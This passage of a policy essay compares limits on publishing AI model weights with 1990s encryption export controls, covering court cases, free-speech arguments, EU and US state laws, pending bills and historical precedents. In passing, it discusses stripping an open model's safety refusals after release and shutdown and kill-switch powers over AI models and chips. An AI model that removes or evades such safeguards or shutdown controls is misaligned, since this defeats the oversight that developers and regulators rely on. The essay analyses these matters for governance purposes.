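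Officials could not have done the same with a published model, because Commerce's export regulations don't cover published software. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on that exclusion, since Fable 5 was widely available. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic's customers could use the model but couldn't obtain a copy. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an essay against the order, argues that an export control works only on something that "lives in one place". It notes that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the ban.

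Commerce might have more power before publication. If it sent Meta a letter about a finished model that was still on Meta's servers, Meta could need a licence to send the unpublished weights to a customer in France. Meta might answer that it was free to publish them to everyone, because publication takes software outside the regulations. No court appears to have resolved this for weights.

Export controls are poorly suited to Chinese models, because an American who downloads one is importing it. Executive Order 13873, which concerns technology from foreign adversaries, was designed for imports. It is based on an emergency-powers law that doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied on that limit when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning the video app TikTok. Congress later passed a law requiring TikTok's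 Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. A ban on Chinese weights would probably also be safer from legal challenge if Congress authorized it.

### Three lawsuits over encryption code

People who argue that the Constitution protects model weights usually start with three lawsuits over encryption code. The rulings support their argument less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests.

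The first case concerned Phil Karn, the engineer who could export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the same code. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington, Charles Richey, ruled for the government. He assumed that the code on the disk was speech, but found that the government was restricting it because foreigners could use it to encrypt messages, not because of any idea it expressed. He also held that courts could not review the decision to treat the disk as a munition. In January 1997 an appeals court sent the case back because control over such software had just moved to the Commerce Department. The January 2000 rule lifted the restriction Karn had challenged, and the case ended without a new ruling on his speech claim.

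Daniel Bernstein had more success in court at first. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and later struck down the licensing system as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because they prevent speech instead of punishing it afterwards.

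On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's decision two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The rules set no firm deadline for a final decision and gave applicants no right to challenge a refusal in court. The majority stressed that it was not treating all software as expression.

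That ruling is no longer law, because on September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the May opinion. The government announced its new export rules that same month, and the case went back to Patel's court before the rehearing. Bernstein challenged the rules that remained, but a judge dismissed his suit in 2003 after the government said it wouldn't enforce them against his research.

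Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing the code, but needed a licence to post the same code online. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, treating source code as mainly a way to make a computer do something. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

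But the Sixth Circuit did not strike down the export rules. It said a court should also consider what the code does and weigh the government's interest in national security, and it sent the case back for the lower court to review the January 2000 changes. Of the three cases, only *Junger* left a lasting appeals-court ruling that source code is speech.

A later case shows that this may not help a publisher much. In 2001 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order barring a magazine from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, because the order targeted what the program did.

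### Whether weights are speech

Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can learn a method by reading them. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. He therefore sees publishing weights as more like distributing a device than expressing an idea.

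An essay in Lawfare argues the opposite. A language model is a model of human expression, built from an enormous amount of it, so the weights are arguably "pure speech" themselves. Developers also choose the training text and decide how the model should answer, much as an editor shapes a magazine. This argument explains why the government shouldn't be able to ban a model for its political opinions, but it is less convincing when the government's worry is that a model can break into computers.

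Researchers have a narrower free-speech claim, because they sometimes publish weights to communicate a result, so that others can repeat an experiment or examine how a model works. A court could protect that use without deciding that every model is speech, much as the Sixth Circuit protected code that programmers exchange.

How much the government would have to prove to defend a restriction depends on whether model weights count as speech and what the restriction targets. If a court treated the restriction as aimed at the ideas in a model, it would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling need and the least restrictive means that would work. If the restriction were aimed at what the model can do, the court would more likely apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. If weights weren't speech,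 almost any reasonable rule would pass.

When the government asked for comments on open models, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits restrictions on both publishing and using them. CDT (2024), which convened the key-recovery experts in 1997, advised more cautiously that the government might have to tailor its policies to satisfy the First Amendment.

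Intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely test for a rule about dangerous capabilities. Even that test requires the government to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. An American ban that left equally capable Chinese models available would be hard to defend, because it would delay attackers very little. A ban on publishing a model well ahead of every open rival would be easier to defend, especially if testing showed that the model could carry out attacks the others couldn't. Evidence on marginal risk could therefore decide whether a restriction is lawful as well as whether it is good policy.

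Vagle wants any licensing system to include protections for speech, and the usual model for these is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for censoring films. The Court said officials could review a film before release only if they decided quickly, went to court themselves to ban it, and had the burden of proving that the ban was justified. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse permission because they dislike the applicant.

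For weights, those principles might produce a procedure like this:

1. The law names the capabilities that can justify a refusal, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.
2. The developer submits the model, and the agency has a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to test it.
3. If the agency misses the deadline, the developer may publish.
4. If the agency wants to stop the release, it asks a judge for an order and presents its evidence, in secret where necessary.
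5. The judge decides promptly, and the developer can appeal.

The third step would be the hardest for safety officials to accept, because a missed deadline could put a dangerous model online for good, whereas a cinema can stop showing a film if a court later bans it. Congress could reduce the danger by letting the agency ask a judge for a short extension, but a long or indefinite delay would bring back the problem the judges found in Bernstein's case.

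The June letter met almost none of these conditions. It named no public standard, gave no detailed reasons and took effect at once. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies in court, though they can still bring constitutional claims. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

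### Duties already in force

The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The Act exempts developers of open-weight models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the models, but they must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

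The exemption requires a free and open-source licence, public weights, and public information about the model's design and use. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that ban commercial use or impose conditions on large users. Ergo's licence would therefore probably not qualify, even though anyone can download the weights.

Open models that pose "systemic risk" are not exempt. The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. According to the Act's introductory text, this notice is especially important for models that developers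 plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

A common estimate of the computing used in pretraining shows how different the European and American thresholds are:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token. Its training would reach 10^25 operations after about 30 trillion tokens, an amount that large developers now use, and 10^26 after about 300 trillion. Later stages of training would add to the total, but a model like Ergo could easily be above the European threshold and below the American ones.

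The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. This could end access to a closed model across Europe, but for an open model it could remove only the official download page, not the copies people already had. Someone who fine-tunes a model generally takes on a new developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original, so a person who removes its refusals in ten minutes doesn't acquire them.

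California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on January 1, 2027. Both focus on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither law exempts open-weight models or requires state approval before a release.

| Law | Computing threshold | Main duties above it | Treatment of open weights |
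|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Loses its exemption if it poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | No exemption |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No exemption |

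SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it protects "unreleased" weights from theft, so it allows developers to release them. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form without an AI model, which is a legal version of marginal risk. The law also applies to smaller developers that train a model above the law's compute threshold, but they have fewer duties.

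Kaplan's statement also points to a weakness in these laws. Under SB 53, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have a safety framework if it has trained any model above 10^26 operations, but it only has to report on new models above that threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be exempt from that reporting, and a company whose models all stayed below the threshold wouldn't be covered at all. Incident reporting also works less well for open models, because the developer may never learn what someone did with a local copy.

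### Federal review and pending bills

The White House's voluntary review excludes open models, probably because users could remove the models' safeguards afterwards, as Tech Brew suggests. According to Forkast, the framework also states that it should not be read as restricting open models after release, but the administration has signalled that it might change the exclusion as the technology advances.

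In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz describes it as mainly a federal version of the California and New York laws, plus the power to order an emergency shutdown. The bill would permanently override state rules and make a new Commerce Department official responsible for enforcement. Its full licensing system would apply only to companies with very high revenue and spending on AI. According to one early analysis, the bill would not end open releases, but its thresholds are a problem because a regulator could change them. Mowshowitz replies that no bill can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

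Representative Ted Lieu co-sponsors another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) argues for a shutdown power by citing the Hugging Face break-in, which involved closed models. A shutdown order would not stop an open-weight model running on other people's machines, so the power would work best on closed models, which are already the easiest to control.

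The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Representative Nate Moran, would cover models based on their capabilities, according to Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Such a threshold could include a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but someone would first have to test the model to find out whether the law applied. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

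## How far the comparison with encryption holds

Anyone can copy model weights, as they can encryption software, so a limit on publishing weights would be about as hard to enforce as the encryption export controls of the 1990s. But a leading model is much harder to make than an encryption program, and the best open models come from China. A limit that only the United States adopts would therefore work less well than the experience of the 1990s suggests, while one that China joins would work better.

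### Lessons people have drawn

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give the usual account in *Sovereign by necessity*, which is that the export controls failed as knowledge of cryptography spread through academic papers and open-source software. They write that open-weight models raise the same problem because they also cost almost nothing to copy. They add that experts can take their knowledge to another country, which would weaken controls on AI over time even if no file leaked.

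Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, reaches a similar view in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper. Gomes writes that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium. Export controls have worked reasonably well on goods that officials can trace, so Gomes recommends controlling chips instead of weights. Gomes also warns that restricting weights would push people towards offshore providers and other places where nobody can monitor them.

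In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2024) concludes that the controls very likely did limit the spread of strong encryption, but that the motivated users who may have most worried security officials still got it. He warns policymakers to be wary of any plan that depends heavily on controlling software or weights. In his view, the government did best around 1979, when it persuaded researchers that some of its concerns were legitimate, and failed after that agreement broke down. But the agreement broke down as businesses began to need encryption, so commercial demand may explain both its collapse and the end of the controls.

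The June 2026 order against Anthropic prompted more comparisons with encryption. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, former Commerce Department official William Reinsch lists encryption alongside night-vision equipment, satellites and fast computers as technologies for which strict American controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere. Most of these are physical, so a control can fail even when the product can be inspected. Still, Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, finds that controls on digital goods have fared far worse than those on physical ones.

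Michael Aaron Cody argues in a July 2026 essay, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, that the order was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. That may be part of the reason it ended, but the government lifted it only after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The order is also weak evidence about published weights. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models stay in the United States and foreigners use them through a cloud service. Anthropic could switch that service off.

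Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, draws almost the opposite lesson from the 1990s. He writes that the debates after the encryption lawsuits established that the government can control intangible code, and that June's new step was applying such controls to a running service. He is right about code that its owner keeps private. But in 2000 the government stopped requiring licences for encryption source code that people published freely, so the precedent gives little support for limiting publication.

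According to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, American restrictions on AI can work only if the companies comply, the technology doesn't leak and nobody replicates it. In the 1990s American companies mostly complied with encryption export controls, but PGP reached foreigners and foreign companies such as Brokat built their own products.

### Export controls and limits on publishing weights

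A limit on publishing weights is the closest parallel to the old export controls, since both are meant to keep a file from reaching people. The table compares encryption software with open-weight models and shows how each difference affects a restriction.

| Property | Encryption software in the 1990s | Open-weight models in 2026 | Effect on a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | None |
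| Cost of making an original | One programmer's time for PGP | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model | Easier to enforce before release |
| Capable producers | Companies in at least 35 countries | A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China | Easier if both countries take part |
| Hardware needed to use it | An ordinary computer | Anything from a laptop to a rack of servers | Easier for the largest models |
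| Effect on other people | Mainly protects its user | Can also help its user attack others | Stronger reason to restrict |
| Ageing | A good cipher can last for decades | Newer models overtake it within months | A delay is worth more against hacking |
| Foreign availability | Many specialised products, but little mass-market software | The strongest open models are Chinese | Harder for the United States alone |
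| Commercial demand | Low at first, then rising with online commerce | Already high | Harder politically |

Open-weight models and encryption software are most alike in that both can be copied. Kimi K3 is a far larger file than PGP, but one person who downloads it can still pass it on to everyone else.

Making an original is very different. Phil Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP, and other programmers could write something similar from published descriptions of the ciphers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that developing a leading model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If its developer withholds it, few others can make an equivalent. That barrier wears away, however, because better training methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. If the cost fell at the same rate, matching a $300 million model would cost:

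- after two years, $300 million ÷ 2^3 ≈ $38 million
- after four years, $300 million ÷ 2^6 ≈ $4.7 million

Cheaper chips and distillation would lower these figures further. A limit on publishing might therefore keep most people from getting a particular ability for a few years, but not permanently.

For now, the high cost keeps the number of producers small. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind leading AI, and all 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries. If each country in an agreement had a 90% chance of enforcing it, independently of the others, the chance that two countries would both enforce it is 0.9^2, or 81%. For the 35 foreign countries that made encryption products in 1999, the chance that all would enforce it is 0.9^35, or about 2.5%. Governments watch one another and don't act independently, but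 an agreement between two is still much easier to keep than one among 35.

Anyone with a personal computer could run PGP, whereas most users of the largest open models depend on a hosting company. Governments can regulate those companies, but they had no similar intermediaries to regulate for encryption software in the 1990s. Regulating hosts wouldn't stop people from running smaller models on a gaming computer, and those models keep getting better.

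An AI model could help someone break into a hospital's network, while encryption could only help them hide the crime. Vermeer therefore thinks the spread of encryption probably posed a smaller national-security risk than those people now discuss for AI. If so, even a partly effective restriction on model weights could prevent more harm than one on encryption, though the greater risk doesn't make weights any easier to control. The two kinds of restriction share a drawback. Export controls on encryption left ordinary Americans with weaker protection, and withholding a model that finds software flaws would also keep it from the people who fix them.

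AI models also fall behind faster than ciphers do. DES was about 20 years old when the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine broke it, and someone who installed a stronger cipher had little reason to replace it. A copy of Kimi K3, by contrast, will be well behind the best models within a year or two. This helps defenders against hacking, who can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that the old one could exploit. It helps much less against disease, because a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen will still be able to do so in ten years.

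Foreign alternatives undermined American controls less in the 1990s than they would now. American companies dominated mass-market software then, but Chinese developers now lead in open models. To restrict open models, the American government would therefore have to control what Americans download from abroad as well as limit American releases. The encryption rules never restricted downloads from abroad.

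Businesses also want open models now, whereas online commerce took years to create much demand for encryption. On July 22, 2026, two days before Nvidia published its open letter, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department on behalf of 179 founders and companies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that these included Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and Proton, which sells encrypted e-mail. The association wanted safeguards to depend on a model's capabilities, users and deployment, not on whether its developer had published it. But the industry may be less united than it was over encryption. A ban on open models would remove closed developers' free rivals, and it is hard to think of a 1990s software company that stood to gain as much from the export controls.

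Before a model is released, the cost of training and the small number of developers give governments a kind of influence they never had over encryption. Once the model is public, governments can still pressure the companies that host it, but its weights are about as hard to control as PGP was.

### Clipper and controls inside the product

The Clipper chip is more like a control built into something the user has, such as the trained refusals in an open model or an off-switch in an AI chip. The user may not want the control and may be able to use a product that lacks it.

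Refusals in an open model have the same technical weakness as Clipper, because users have the mechanism that enforces the rule and can tamper with it. Criminals can also avoid them, as they could avoid Clipper, by choosing another model or downloading a copy that someone has already altered. But ordinary customers have much less reason to avoid refusals, which don't let the police read anyone's conversations or require a list of keys that could be stolen. Many companies also want some safeguards, since a bank, for example, gains nothing from a chatbot that explains how to make poison. A model with safeguards can therefore attract many more customers than Clipper phones did, even though it won't stop a user who means harm.

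Gomes considers adoption a bigger problem than engineering for controls built into chips. One proposal, FlexHEG, would put a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. The second processor could check whether the owner was following agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, without revealing details of the work. Gomes cites a warning by AI policy researcher Lennart Heim that even allied countries might avoid chips that someone else could turn off remotely.

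Clipper's potential buyers could use ordinary encryption software instead, but buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and software can't replace them. If the United States required an off-switch in every exported chip, many foreign customers would probably have to accept it until rival chips were good enough.

If satellite navigation is a guide, an off-switch in AI chips might be effective for years while also giving other governments a reason to pay for replacements. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone was enough to make others build alternatives. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars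 on their own systems (Galileo, a revived GLONASS and BeiDou). Those projects took years, and people kept using GPS in the meantime.

Gomes suggests several ways to make such controls more acceptable. Chips could check their operating licences without an internet connection. A missed check-in could reduce what a chip can do instead of shutting it off at once, and several parties would have to sign an order before it took effect. Clipper also divided control, but American agencies held both halves of each key, so the division did not reassure foreign buyers. Requiring signatures from several governments would reassure them more, though the governments might not agree in time to stop a dangerous training run.

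Gomes would also loosen export rules for chipmakers that include certified safety features. The Clinton administration offered a similar bargain over key recovery, which attracted companies but not customers. Regulators could require working chips before granting any benefit, but they would still have to persuade customers to buy them.

### Controls that partly held

The argument that limits on weights will fail because encryption controls failed rests on one case. People may cite that case because the controls failed, while a control that quietly delayed something for decades attracts less attention. Vermeer looked at four technologies, but he chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. A fairer test would include controls that partly worked, to find out why they did better than those that failed.

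CoCom, the Western allies' export-control group, restricted sales of computers and other strategic technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, judge that the controls broadly worked, although they leaked throughout. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools, which helped it build quieter submarines. The Norwegian paperwork described the goods as spare parts for a civilian facility, and the Japanese paperwork described the machines as older models that CoCom allowed.

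CoCom had several advantages. Its members included the leading manufacturers, and the Soviet Union had little access to foreign engineers and no computer companies that could compete abroad. Smuggled machines were also scarce. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. They would not have had to compete for an AI model, because each could have had its own copy.

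It's hard to know how much CoCom slowed Soviet computing, since this wasteful competition would have slowed it anyway. CoCom also offers only limited encouragement for controls on China today, because China recruits foreign specialists, sells technology around the world and can retaliate by withholding rare-earth minerals. Reinsch notes in the CSIS essay that leaks mattered little when the United States had no hostile near-competitor, but can make a big difference now.

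CoCom stopped controlling mass-market encryption software in 1991 but continued to control other technology until 1994. This fits the view that software is harder to control, but the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so the members also had less to fear.

Controls on nuclear weapons have held better than many people expected. President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten countries have ever had them, and one, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. The knowledge was harder to contain. In 1946 Congress barred Americans from giving other countries information on the industrial use of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors have since concentrated on things they can detect, such as uranium, plutonium, weapons tests and missiles.

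Vermeer compares his four technologies partly by how hard it is to enter the field and whether there are physical materials to control. Nuclear technology has high barriers to entry and controllable materials, while encryption has neither. Training a leading model looks more like nuclear technology, because it takes a lot of money and thousands of scarce chips, but running a small published model looks more like encryption. The nuclear comparison therefore supports controlling chips or acting before a model is released much more than trying to recover weights afterwards.

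Genetic engineering is a different kind of exception, because a control held for a time even though the knowledge was public and the barriers to entry were low. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that altered microbes might spread and cause cancer, and they asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments. Universities and companies everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including scientists from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work.

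Vermeer attributes this success to a small group of researchers who largely agreed about the risks and kept the discussion to technical questions of safety. The pause was also temporary. Despite later norms against editing human embryos, a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Some researchers had known of his plans and hadn't stopped him. By then more people and commercial interests were involved, and they disagreed about the ethics.

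The leading developers of open models are also a small group, but they compete for customers and don't agree on how dangerous their models are. In 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a call to pause training the most powerful models, but Vermeer notes that even many signatories ignored it. Developers might be more willing to delay each release for a few weeks so that others could run agreed safety tests. Such a delay would have a narrow purpose and a definite end, which made the Asilomar pause easier to accept, but one developer could undo it by publishing early.
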